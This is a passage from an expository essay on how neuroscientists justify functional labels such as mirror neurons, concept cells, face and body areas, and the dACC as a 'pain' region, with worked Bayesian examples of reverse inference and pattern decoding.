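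Other researchers extended the label to empathy, language and imitation. Some proposed that a faulty mirror system causes the social difficulties of autistic people, an idea known as the broken-mirror hypothesis. The evidence in monkeys could not support most of this, because macaques have no language and adult macaques do not imitate. Direct evidence from people was scarce. In 2010 Roy Mukamel and colleagues found some cells with mirror properties in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, but in different brain areas from those studied in monkeys. Bonini and colleagues examined 1,678 articles that cite the five most-cited papers on monkey mirror neurons. Only 8% reported work on animals, while about 60% studied people, mostly with indirect methods such as brain imaging, and 32% were theoretical.

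### Hickok's objections

The best-known critique is Hickok's *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009). The Parma group already held that the other cells in F5 link sights, sounds and touches to movements. Hickok starts from this view and argues that anyone who says mirror neurons do more has to show how they differ from those cells.

His most basic objection is that no experiment on monkeys had tested the claim. Researchers had measured when the cells fired, but not what the monkeys understood. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* makes the same objection, arguing that if mirror activity is the measure of understanding, no result could disprove the claim that mirror neurons produce understanding.

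The meaning of "understanding" was also unclear. In 1996 Gallese and colleagues defined it as the capacity to recognise that someone is performing an action, to distinguish the action from similar ones and to use this information to act appropriately. Hickok replies that a person who sees someone flailing their arms can do all of this and call an ambulance, even though mirror neurons should not respond to movements that aren't directed at an object. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, finds that researchers use the term for perceiving an action, identifying its goal and working out the person's intentions, although evidence about perceiving an action is not evidence about working out intentions.

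In Hickok's example, someone who tips a bottle over a glass may be pouring, filling, emptying or, if told not to touch the bottle, rebelling. The movement is the same in each case, so a copy of it in the observer's motor system cannot show which description is right. The same action can also involve different movements, since a person can fill a glass from a tap, in a lake or by asking someone else to do it.

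Neurons in the superior temporal sulcus (STS), a groove along the side of the brain, looked like better candidates for recognising actions. They respond to walking, head turning, reaching, tearing and many other actions, and they do not seem to fire when the monkey itself acts. The STS sends signals to a parietal area that connects to F5. Actions could therefore be recognised in the STS and the result passed to F5, as researchers already supposed for objects.

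One of the original controls also failed. In 2007 Tkach and colleagues found mirror neurons in the primary motor cortex, where Gallese and colleagues had seen no response. This reopened the possibility that mirror activity is a movement command that the monkey does not carry out.

### Hidden actions, sounds and goals

Defenders of the theory relied mainly on three experiments. In the first, Umiltà and colleagues (2001) showed a monkey an object and then hid it behind a screen. When the experimenter reached behind the screen, more than half of the mirror neurons they tested still responded, although the monkey could not see the grasp. The cells do not respond to a mimed grasp, so Rizzolatti and Craighero concluded that they reflect what the action means rather than how it looks.

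Kohler and colleagues (2002) played the sound of a peanut shell cracking or paper ripping without showing the action, and about 15% of mirror neurons responded. Fogassi and colleagues (2005) recorded from 41 mirror neurons in the parietal cortex while a monkey watched someone grasp something either to eat it or to put it in a container. Fifteen responded only to grasping to eat, and four only to grasping to place. The cells responded before the second half of the action began, so the researchers suggested that the cells helped the monkey predict the person's goal.

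These results rule out the simplest alternative, that the cells respond only to the sight of a hand touching an object. Hickok offers other explanations that do not require understanding. A monkey that has seen the object can keep it in memory, and the remembered object can have the same effect as a visible one. The sound of cracking can be linked to the action because the two have often occurred together. In the third experiment, a grasp that leads to eating may prompt the monkey's motor system to prepare for food in the mouth, and the parietal cells may be responding to that preparation.

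Hickok also argued, less convincingly, that if a response to sound shows that a cell codes meaning, the 85% without such a response do not code it. A reviewer of his paper called this argument "totally nonsense" because the other cells might code the same meaning from vision alone. The reviewer was right that a cell's failure to respond to a sound is poor evidence about what it codes when there is something to see. But a response to sound is similarly limited as evidence that a cell codes meaning, since learned links between sounds, objects and movements would also produce such a response.

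Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia (2010) replied to the critics by distinguishing visual labelling from understanding "from the inside", which requires the observer's own motor abilities. They regard only the second as real understanding. People who can't bark or play the saxophone can still label these actions, so the distinction makes the theory compatible with Hickok's examples, but it also makes the theory's claim much narrower. The theory now needs a measure of understanding from the inside that isn't just a measure of mirror activity.

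### A match produced by learning

Cecilia Heyes explains the match between seen and performed actions differently. When a monkey grasps a peanut, it usually sees its own hand grasping the peanut. The motor cell for grasping and the visual cells that respond to a grasp are therefore repeatedly active together, which strengthens the connection between them. Eventually the sight of anybody's grasp can activate the motor cell. People also see and perform the same action at once when they dance in time with others or when a parent imitates them. In her account, the kind of learning that makes a dog salivate at a bell can produce the match without any special process for understanding others.

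This account predicts that the right experience can change the match. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) tested this in people using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse through the skull makes the neurons underneath fire. A pulse over the motor cortex makes the hand twitch. Before training, the index finger responded more when people watched an index finger move, and the little finger responded more when they watched a little finger move. People were then trained to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the other way round. After training, the pattern reversed. The participants presumably still knew which finger they were looking at, so the training had changed this measure of mirroring without changing their understanding of the movement. Heyes told BrainFacts that "it's very easy to make mirror neurons" (*What Scientists Learned Amid the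 Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*).

The finding bears on the two philosophical accounts of function. If natural selection did not favour mirror neurons for understanding actions, "for action understanding" is false as a claim about what they evolved to do, but they could still have that causal role today. *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that mirror neurons may arise from ordinary learned associations and later contribute to understanding.

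Researchers still dispute the origin of the match. Bonini and colleagues cite a monkey that lacked the usual cells responding to others' actions in one frontal area. The monkey had a genetic variant that does not impair associative learning. They take this as a sign that genes set up some of the circuitry that experience then adjusts.

### Evidence from damage and stimulation

If the motor system is the basis of action understanding, damage to it should make actions harder to understand. Fogassi and colleagues had shown in 2001 that disrupting F5 impairs a monkey's grasping, but nobody had reported that it also impairs the monkey's perception of grasping. Rizzolatti and Craighero answered that a fair test was not feasible, because the system spans both halves of the brain and several areas, other mechanisms also recognise actions, and damage to the whole system would cause more general problems.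 These practical difficulties are real, but they meant that the strongest version of the theory had not been tested in the most direct way in the one species where researchers had recorded the cells.

Evidence from human patients is more extensive. Negri and colleagues (2007) tested 37 people with damage to one side of the brain. Those who were worse at using objects also tended to be worse at recognising mimed actions, with a correlation of 0.58. But some individuals had lost one ability and kept the other. In a study of 22 patients by Tessari and colleagues (2007), one person scored 57% at using objects and 100% on a recognition test, while another scored 100% at using objects and 20% at recognising actions. The first kind of patient matters more here because the strong theory rules out intact recognition alongside poor production.

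Speech provides a similar test. People with Broca's aphasia, usually after large injuries to the left frontal lobe, have great difficulty speaking. But in one study, nine such patients understood single words as well as healthy people did across 236 test items. People with Broca's aphasia often do badly when asked whether two nonsense syllables are the same, which some researchers take as evidence for a motor theory of speech. But another study found 19 patients who were impaired on syllables and still matched every spoken word to the right picture, and nine others who showed the opposite pattern. Judging syllables apparently requires some ability that ordinary comprehension does not.

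Attempts to locate the crucial damage have produced mixed results. Pazzaglia and colleagues (2008) linked poor recognition of gestures to injuries in the inferior frontal gyrus. Hickok replotted their data and found that, among patients with poor recognition, those with the most damage there scored about the same as those with the least. In two other experiments, disrupting the premotor cortex with magnetic stimulation made people slower or less accurate at matching pictures of body postures. This is good evidence that the area contributes to the task, but people can match two postures without knowing what either person is doing.

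### What is left of the label

In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed a further decade of work and concluded that brain areas containing mirror neurons contribute to low-level processing of observed actions, such as telling one grip from another, but not to inferring people's intentions. The motor system helps listeners tell speech sounds apart in noise. The evidence is strongest for imitation. Studies of patients, brain stimulation and imaging together indicate that areas containing mirror neurons play a causal part in copying body movements.

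They are careful to refer to brain areas, because stimulation and injury affect every cell in a region. In the 1996 recordings, 83% of the sampled F5 cells were not mirror neurons. A functional label may therefore be right for the area even if it does not apply to the mirror neurons. Bonini and colleagues accept much the same list of functions for mirror-neuron regions but are far more optimistic about the wider theory.

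Claims that extend mirror neurons to autism and social life have less support. Hobson and Bishop (2017), in *The interpretation of mu suppression as an index of mirror neuron activity*, reviewed studies that infer mirror activity from a brain rhythm recorded on the scalp. The studies had largely failed to give robust evidence that mirror activity plays a role in language, social processing or autism. Yates and Hobson (2020), in *Continuing to look in the mirror*, found insufficient support for the original broken-mirror hypothesis, but thought a model in which other systems control mirroring differently in autistic people was more promising.

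Some newer recordings point towards a function that the name "mirror neuron" does not suggest. Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, studied 64 F5 cells that send signals towards the spinal cord. About half changed their firing when the monkey watched a grasp. Seventeen fired when the monkey grasped food but stopped firing completely when it watched. The researchers speculate that this pause in firing helps to stop the monkey from making the movement itself. Later work on the primary motor cortex fits this idea, since activity there while a monkey watches a movement looks more like activity when it holds back a movement than when it makes one.

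Research on rats comes closer to the evidence that a functional label needs, because researchers tested a rival label and measured behaviour as well as firing. Some cells in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain and emotion, respond when another rat receives a shock. They don't respond to a sound that the rat has learned to fear, which counts against the broader label "anything frightening". When researchers silenced the region with a drug, rats froze less when they saw another rat being shocked. The drug silenced other cells too, so the result doesn't prove that these neurons cause the freezing.

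Bonini and colleagues now suggest that much of the system's function may depend on cells that respond only to others and cells that control the animal's own behaviour, rather than on individual cells that do both. Single neurons that respond in both conditions would then be less important to the system than the early papers assumed. Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) reports that the backlash drove the term out of much scientific discussion, although the recordings were never seriously doubted.

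### Concept cells

Striking names are better justified for cells in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures. The team first showed each patient around 90 pictures to see which ones produced a response, then showed several different pictures of the same people and places. They recorded from 993 units, which were either single cells or small groups of cells that the software could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

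One cell, which became famous as the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", fired in response to varied photographs of the actress and hardly at all to other faces. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A written name and a photograph have almost no visual features in common, so a label based on appearance, such as "this hairstyle", can't explain the result. Researchers later found artificial units that respond to a similar range of inputs in CLIP, a network trained on images and text.

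The evidence still doesn't fully support the name. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, and another cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*. In 2015, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried showed patients composite pictures of a person at a landmark. After a few viewings, some cells that had responded only to the person began to respond to the landmark. The Aniston cell may have been a "*Friends*" cell, or part of a changing set of associations that no short phrase describes.

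Testing only 90 or so pictures makes a cell look more exclusive than it is. Quian Quiroga's group later estimated that a cell of this kind might respond to between 50 and 150 of the 10,000 to 30,000 things a person can recognise, which is about one in 200. Suppose the researchers test such a cell on 90 unrelated subjects, and each has an independent chance of 0.005 of producing a response. The probability that exactly one does, given that at least one does, is

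$$\frac{90 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{89}}{1 - 0.995^{90}} \approx 0.79$$

A cell found to respond to something would therefore seem to respond to only one subject nearly four times out of five, even if dozens of others would also have activated it. The experiment supports the label "responds to Jennifer Aniston", but justifying "responds only to Jennifer Aniston" would require many more pictures, ideally including people and places that the patient associates with her. Neither label shows what the cell does. Its location suggests a role in memory, but the recordings did not test whether the patient would remember Aniston less well without it.

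### Why body cells respond to objects

Researchers can also learn from responses that don't fit a label. Some areas of the macaque's visual cortex contain cells that respond more to faces than to objects, and others contain cells that respond more to bodies. Cells in both kinds of area also respond strongly to certain objects. These responses could be errors by a face or body detector, or signs that the cells respond to shapes common in faces or bodies.

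Several findings suggest that face cells respond to shapes rather than to faces as such. Bardon and colleagues (2022) generated images that excited face cells as strongly as possible, and people did not rate the images as looking like faces. Vinken and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on cells' responses to pictures without faces and could then predict the same cells' responses to faces. But newer recordings from Doris Tsao's laboratory challenge the idea that face cells process faces and objects by the same principles.

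Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, applied a similar test to body-selective areas in two macaques. They recorded responses to 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in different poses, with each recording channel picking up a small group of neurons rather than a single cell. For each channel, they then trained a model to predict the response from the features that an existing image-recognition network extracts from a picture. The prediction is a weighted sum of the feature values *a*, with learned weights *w*, like an activation along a direction.

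The researchers trained each model without using the neurons' responses to objects. If the model could still predict those responses, the features that explained the channel's response to bodies must also explain part of its response to objects. The researchers used each model to choose objects from a set of 6,857, including those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and showed them to the monkeys. Predicted and actual responses had a statistically significant positive correlation in 93.7% of channels in the rear area and 95.3% in the area further forward.

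To see which features were responsible, they paired each object that produced a strong response with the most similar body picture. Similarity here depended on the neurons being studied. The researchers multiplied each picture's features by the channel's weights and measured how closely the two resulting lists pointed in the same direction:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, a_{1,i}\, a_{2,i}}{\lVert w \odot a_1 \rVert \, \lVert w \odot a_2 \rVert}$$

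The symbol ⊙ means multiplying corresponding entries. A feature counts towards the score only if it is present in both pictures and matters to that channel. The method then traces these shared features back to the pixels of both pictures and highlights the parts that contribute most.

The highlighted parts of objects often resembled particular parts of a body. Long structures matched arms and shoulders, and other objects matched tails, heads or torsos. Some channels preferred stubby objects, which matched the macaque in a crouch. These matches are more specific than an earlier description of body cells as preferring "spiky" objects. In one case, two channels responded to the same object, one because part of it resembled a leg and the other because part of it resembled a torso.

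"Body-selective" still accurately describes these channels' average responses, but "body detector" is harder to defend if a limb-shaped piece of an object can also trigger them. The cells might still help the monkey find bodies, because animals often use imperfect cues, and Lappe and colleagues did not test what later brain areas do with the signal. Their pictures also come from channels where the model predicted responses to objects fairly well, and even there some objects that produced strong responses had no clear match among the bodies. The highlighting shows which parts of an image drive the model's predictions, and these may not be the parts that drive the neurons. The researchers suggest checking this directly by showing the monkeys the highlighted fragments on their own and seeing whether the cells still fire.

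## Brain scans that show overlapping activity

In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people who were considering moral dilemmas. Several regions were more active when people considered whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train than when they considered whether to pull a lever to divert the train. Researchers at the time associated those regions with emotion, so the team concluded that the footbridge dilemma engaged people's emotions more. Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference. Most imaging experiments directly support only the opposite inference, because the researchers choose the task and then see which regions respond.

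Labels for brain regions encourage reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from brain activity. Anyone who accepts the label "emotion region" will infer emotion from the next scan in which the region is active. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack observed that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, used such arguments to explain unexpected activity. The arguments are deductively invalid because other processes may activate the same region, just as a street may be wet from washing rather than rain. Reverse inference can still provide evidence, and Poldrack showed how to calculate how much.

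### How much activity reveals about a process

Let *M* mean that a mental process is engaged and *A* that a region is active. The vertical bar means "given", so *P(A | M)* is the probability that the region is active given that the process is engaged. There are two ways to write the probability that both are true:

$$P(M \mid A)\,P(A) = P(A \mid M)\,P(M)$$

The region can be active either with the process or without it, so *P(A)* is the sum of those two cases. Dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule:

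$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A \mid M)\,P(M) + P(A \mid \lnot M)\,P(\lnot M)}$$

Here ¬*M* means that the process is not engaged, and *P(M)* is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan. Suppose a region is active in 80% of cases when the process is engaged and in 20% when it isn't. With a prior of 0.5, activity raises the probability of the process to 0.80. With a prior of 0.1, the result is

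$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

In 1,000 such scans, people would be using the process in 100, and the region would be active in 80 of those. The region would also be active in 180 of the other 900. Most scans with activity would therefore come from people who were not using the process, even though activity is four times as likely when the process is in use.

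That factor of four is the Bayes factor, the ratio of *P(A | M)* to *P(A | ¬M)*. It measures the region's selectivity and doesn't depend on the prior. By a common convention, a Bayes factor of 1 to 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, the region of the left frontal lobe best known for its role in speech. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside a 20 mm wide cube in that area.

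| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is 2.3. Activity in the cube raises the probability that language is involved from a prior of 0.5 to 0.69, or from a prior of 0.1 to only 0.20. Activity alone was weak evidence even for one of the best-known labels in neuroscience. According to the database, more than half of the comparisons that activated the area had nothing to do with language.

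The result depends on where researchers draw the region's boundaries. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 with a cube 4 mm wide at the same centre, and fell to 1.7 with one 40 mm wide. The result also depends on the database's categories. "Language" covers reading, listening and grammar, which may involve different processes, and someone doing a task in the "other" column may have been talking to themselves.

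In *When fixing problems kills personal development*, Jack, Passarelli and Boyatzis (2023) compared brain activity during simulated coaching conversations with activity while people attended to either the large letter or the small ones in a figure such as an E made of Rs. The tasks overlapped in areas known to help resolve conflicts of attention. The researchers called this "compelling biological evidence" that thinking about one's ideal self conflicts with thinking about one's real self. The strength of that evidence depends on how often those areas are active without any such conflict, which the overlap doesn't show.

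### Defences of reverse inference

Evidence from behaviour can strengthen a reverse inference by raising the prior. Greene's team also found that people took longer to approve of pushing the man than to give other answers. The team inferred that those who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction, and Poldrack accepts that such evidence can help. But Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that the scans distinguished the two kinds of dilemma, not the two kinds of answer. The scans therefore gave no direct evidence that emotion leads people to refuse.

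Researchers can also measure selectivity across many tasks. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, combined data from 30 studies, with 837 people and 196 experimental conditions. They described each condition with terms from a shared vocabulary, such as "faces", "digits" or "left hand", and trained classifiers to predict the terms from brain activity. They tested the classifiers on three studies left out of training, and repeated this 100 times with different studies left out. The classifiers could predict terms for tasks they had never encountered, so they had learned more than the quirks of particular experiments. However, most of the terms describe what people saw or did, so the results support well-tested response labels more than claims about the mental processes between seeing and doing.

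The philosopher Edouard Machery (2014) defends reverse inference as a comparison between hypotheses. Suppose people solve a problem either by calculating or by recalling the answer, and a brain region is active in 60% of cases when they calculate and 20% when they recall. Activity in the region then favours calculation by three to one. It doesn't matter if the region also responds to music, provided that music plays no part in the task. Florian Hutzler (2014) similarly argues that researchers should estimate selectivity within the kind of task they are studying, where it may be much higher than across tasks in general. However, the better of the two hypotheses may still be wrong. If people were guessing, activity in the region would still favour calculation over recall by three to one.

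Even a highly reliable reverse inference may not reveal a region's function. In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf compares some brain activity to a medical biomarker, which can help doctors detect a disease without being its cause. If one region carries out a process and reliably activates a second, activity in the second region will also predict the process, even though that region doesn't carry it out. Weiskopf therefore separates predictive reverse inference, which needs only a reliable correlation, from functional reverse inference, which also claims that the correlation holds because the region's function is to carry out the process.

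### Does exclusion hurt?

Research on social pain, the distress of rejection or loss, is a real counterpart to the invented "suffering" feature that responds to both injury and exclusion. In 2003 Naomi Eisenberger, Matthew Lieberman and Kipling Williams scanned the brains of 13 people who thought they were playing a computer game of catch with two others, though a program controlled both. In one round the other players kept including the participant, and in a later round they threw the ball only to each other after the first few throws.

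The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere, above the fibres that join the two. Part of it was more active during exclusion than during inclusion, and people who reported more distress had more activity there. The correlation was 0.88, which is probably an overestimate because it came from only 13 people. Earlier studies had linked activity in the dACC to physical pain, particularly to how unpleasant the pain was. The team concluded that social and physical pain have a similar basis in the brain.

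Exclusion from a game is also unexpected, so activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) could be labeled "expectancy violation" instead of "social pain". Somerville, Heatherton and Kelley (2006) tried to separate the two. Participants guessed whether people in photographs would like them, then learned what those people had supposedly decided. The dACC responded when the decision contradicted the participant's guess, whether or not it was welcome. A lower part of the cingulate distinguished acceptance from rejection. This counts against "social pain" as a label for all dACC activity in such experiments, but being ignored by two strangers for several minutes may affect people differently from learning of a single decision.

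Ethan Kross and colleagues (2011) used a stronger form of rejection. They recruited 40 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. Each participant looked at a photograph of their former partner while thinking about the rejection and, in a separate task, felt painful heat on the arm. The responses overlapped in the dACC and in two areas associated with the bodily sensation of pain, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula. The team checked the locations in the two sensory areas against a database of more than 500 studies and reported that activity there predicted physical pain with a probability of up to 88%. They were trying to measure selectivity instead of assuming it, but the percentage depends on how many pain studies are in the database.

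### The claim that the dACC is selective for pain

Clairis and Lopez-Persem report in *Debates on the dorsomedial prefrontal/dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* that researchers have linked the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) and its surroundings to more than fifteen mental processes. In 2015, Lieberman and Eisenberger argued in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* that most of this variety was misleading because it rested on the wrong conditional probability. Many tasks activate the dACC, but its activity is not necessarily equally good evidence for all of them.

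They used Neurosynth, a program that extracts words and the coordinates of brain activity from published articles. Their version covered 10,903 studies. For a given location, Neurosynth estimates how much more likely a term such as "pain" is to appear in an article that reports activity there. They chose eight evenly spaced points along the dACC and compared "pain" with "executive" (planning and control), "conflict" and "salience" (how much something stands out).

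"Pain" met their statistical threshold at seven of the eight points and scored significantly higher than the other three terms at each of those seven. "Conflict" met the threshold at one point, and "executive" and "salience" met it at none. At six points, "pain" ranked first among the several hundred psychological terms in the database. They also argued that many reports of cognitive activity in the dACC actually came from the supplementary motor area just above it.

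Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, replied within days in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). He accepted that parts of the dACC respond more often in pain studies than in many others, but denied that this shows they are selective for pain. The rankings used *z*-scores, which measure how confident one can be that an association exists, not how strong it is. Four times as many studies give roughly twice the *z*-score for an association of the same strength. The number of studies can't explain why "pain", with 410, outscored "executive", with 531, but it matters when "pain" is ranked against hundreds of rarer terms.

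When Yarkoni ranked the terms by strength, "pain" usually didn't come first. At one point in the dACC, the estimates were 86% for "experiencing", 82% for "pain" and 81% for "empathic". At another, "aversive" and "anxiety disorders" had the highest estimates, at 79%, and "pain" was noticeably lower, near "heart" and "taste". Estimates for rare terms are unreliable, as Lieberman and Eisenberger had pointed out, so these rankings don't establish that another term has the strongest link to the dACC. Yarkoni also compared pain studies directly with studies of other topics. Pain activated the dACC significantly more often than emotion or touch did, but not significantly more often than salience, fear or control of the heart and other organs. These comparisons used only a few hundred studies, so they could have missed real differences.

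The experiments may also favour pain. A hot plate reliably causes intense pain inside a scanner, whereas a frightening photograph seldom causes much fear. Even if the dACC responded to pain and fear in the same way, it would appear in a larger share of pain studies than fear studies because the pain was stronger.

Lieberman and Eisenberger's anatomical argument also ruled out the location that the 2003 exclusion study had linked to distress. Yarkoni looked up that location and found that it was in the region they were now excluding, above the dACC, and that Neurosynth showed no significant association with pain there. A later meta-analysis of 33 rejection studies gave them better evidence. Its strongest result was inside the dACC, at a location where "pain" was the leading term.

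### Why 82% can mean 15%

Neurosynth's percentages are easy to misread because the program sets every prior to 0.5, as if half of all articles were about pain. In reality, 410 of the 10,903 articles counted towards the term, or 3.8%. An estimate of 82% at a prior of 0.5 implies a Bayes factor of 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. At the actual frequency, the odds become

$$\frac{410}{10{,}493} \times 4.6 \approx 0.18$$

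which is a probability of about 15%. Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, contrasted maps for pain under the two kinds of prior. Both figures can be right. The first suggests that activity makes the term "pain" considerably more likely, and the second that most articles reporting activity there are still about something else.

In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues got a similar result by counting studies by hand. They found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of one of the seven supposedly pain-selective points and classified the first 240 by their titles and abstracts. Half were about cognition, 20% about social or emotional processes, and 12% about pain. Anyone who inferred pain from activity at that point would therefore usually be wrong.

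Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that their critics had ignored the larger number of cognition studies. By their count, 18% of the 240 studies concerned pain, and some cognitive terms had up to five times as many studies in the database as the pain terms. After they corrected for this difference, pain accounted for 34% of the expected activity and the largest cognitive term for 7%.

The correction is reasonable if the question is which topic activates the point most readily, because how often researchers study a topic has no bearing on how the brain responds to it. But even on the corrected figures, about two-thirds of the activity would come from other topics, so the correction doesn't show that the region is selective for pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger had also proposed that the dACC responds to threats to survival in general, including hunger, thirst and rejection. Yarkoni and Wager's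 team both pointed out that a region that responds to all of these is not selective for pain.

Their anatomical argument has stronger support. In a later experiment, researchers induced pain, prediction errors and conflict between responses in the same people. The two cognitive effects overlapped in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and the response to pain was lower down. This supports a real division between neighbouring areas, but the experiment compared pain with only two alternatives.

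### "Pain" activity without pain

Tim Salomons and colleagues (2016) tested the "pain" label in people who can't feel pain. Researchers often call the anterior cingulate, insula, thalamus and several other regions the "pain matrix" because painful stimuli reliably activate them. The team scanned four healthy people and two people with a rare mutation that stops pain signals from leaving the body's sensory nerves but preserves touch. During the scans, everyone received sharp pressure that would normally hurt. The same regions responded in both groups.

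Two patients are enough to refute the claim that this activity always means pain. Their brains could have developed unusually, and the result doesn't show that the regions contribute nothing to pain in other people. The result fits the idea that much of the activity is a response to any sudden, attention-grabbing event, including pain, loud noises and flashes of light.

Evidence from surgery and electrical stimulation also suggests that the dACC contributes to pain without being specific to it. Lieberman and Eisenberger cite patients and animals with damage to the dACC as evidence that it supports the distress of pain, but not the sense of where the pain is or how strong it is. In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a nearby part of the cingulate in two people with epilepsy. Both described a sense that a challenge was coming and a determination to get through it, which someone who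 knew the region only by the label "pain" would not have expected.

### Why overlap need not mean shared neurons

Even if pain and exclusion activate the same voxels in the same person, they may involve different neurons within each voxel. Researchers often blur their images slightly to reduce noise and then average them across people, which can make neighbouring areas appear to overlap even when they are separate in every individual.

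Pattern analysis recovers some of the detail lost by averaging a region's activity. Researchers train a classifier on the relative activity of the region's voxels. If pain cells are more common in some voxels and exclusion cells in others, the two conditions will produce different patterns even when the region's average is the same.

The table shows what a scan of two voxels could reveal if every active neuron added equally to the signal. Each pair gives the number of active neurons in the first and second voxel.

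| Arrangement of neurons | Pain | Exclusion | Pain neurons also active in exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, mixed unevenly | 3,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 3,000 | none |
| Separate, mixed evenly | 2,000 and 2,000 | 2,000 and 2,000 | none |
| Partly shared | 3,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 3,000 | half |

In all three arrangements, pain and exclusion activate the region equally. The first and third produce the same pair of patterns, although half of the neurons are shared in one and none in the other. In the second, pain and exclusion produce identical patterns even though no neuron responds to both. Different patterns therefore show that the two populations of active neurons are not the same, but not that they are completely separate. Identical patterns can't show that the neurons are shared.

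Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues (2014) applied pattern analysis to the social pain dispute. Sixty people who had recently gone through a break-up felt painful heat or harmless warmth, and on other trials saw photographs of their former partner or a friend. The team trained one classifier to distinguish heat from warmth and another to distinguish the ex-partner from the friend. On people left out of the training, the first classifier was right 92% of the time and the second 80%.

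They then tested the pain classifier on the photographs and the rejection classifier on the heat, and both performed at chance. The patterns for pain and rejection were also uncorrelated within the dACC. Two of the researchers, Wager and Kross, had worked on the earlier study that emphasised the overlap.

This is much better evidence than overlap, because a strong common response to "suffering" should have helped at least one classifier work on the other task. It doesn't rule out a small group of shared neurons, or a shared process that affected the averages more than the patterns. A photograph of a former partner may also arouse longing, anger or memories of holidays, and any of these could have helped the rejection classifier succeed.

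### What decoding adds and leaves open

Cross-condition decoding means testing a classifier on a condition that was not used in its training. It is the imaging equivalent of adding a new row to the "suffering" table. Its value depends on how different the new condition is from the training conditions. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) explains this with pictures of cats and dogs.

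A classifier that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog shows only that the two pictures produce different activity. If the classifier also works on pictures of new cats and dogs, the brain region carries information that generalises across animals, though that information might concern the shape of the ears or the eyes. Artificial pictures that contain only some of these features could narrow down which information the region carries.

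Successful cross-condition decoding may have several explanations. In 2016, Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues found patterns in parts of the insula and cingulate that carried over between pain, disgust and unfair treatment. These patterns could reflect unpleasantness, but the three experiences also share arousal and a tendency to hold attention. A comparison with exciting good news would help separate unpleasantness from the other two explanations.

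A classifier's weights are also an unreliable source of labels, because a voxel can have a large weight and contain no relevant information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a case in which one voxel carries a signal mixed with noise and its neighbour carries only the same noise. The classifier does best if it subtracts the neighbour's activity, so the neighbour receives a substantial negative weight. Someone who read the weights as a map of function would give the neighbour a functional label, even though it only helps the classifier cancel noise.

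Weiskopf doubts that pattern analysis can solve the problem of reverse inference by itself. Classifiers use any difference that improves their predictions, often across large parts of the brain, and their results can be unstable. They also can't distinguish causes from side effects. Like probes, they can't show that the brain uses the information they detect.

### The fusiform face area

The label "fusiform face area" (FFA) came from brain imaging, and several other kinds of evidence have since supported it. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, an area of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded more to faces than to the objects, and the researchers named this area the FFA.

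They then tested other labels in the area they had already identified in each person. The area responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, so patches of light and dark were not enough to explain the response. It responded more to faces than to houses, which counted against a general role in telling apart members of one category. It also responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, which weakened the label "human body parts". The difference remained when people had to watch for repeated pictures, which required attention to both faces and hands. Each test used only five people but could have proved the face label wrong.

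Isabel Gauthier and colleagues proposed a different label for the face area, suggesting that it might serve expert recognition of any kind, since most people are experts at recognising individual faces. In 1999 they trained people to recognise "greebles", a family of invented objects with similar parts, and found that the area's responses to greebles increased with training. The next year they reported that the area responded more to cars in car experts and to birds in bird experts.

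The labels "faces" and "expertise" imply different roles for activity in the FFA. Kalanit Grill-Spector, Nicholas Knouf and Kanwisher (2004) showed people pictures so briefly that they often failed to recognise them. FFA activity was higher when people successfully detected or identified a face. In car experts, it didn't track success at identifying cars in the same way. This favours "faces" over "expertise", but it doesn't account for the extra response to cars and birds, which may occur because experts pay more attention to the things they know about.

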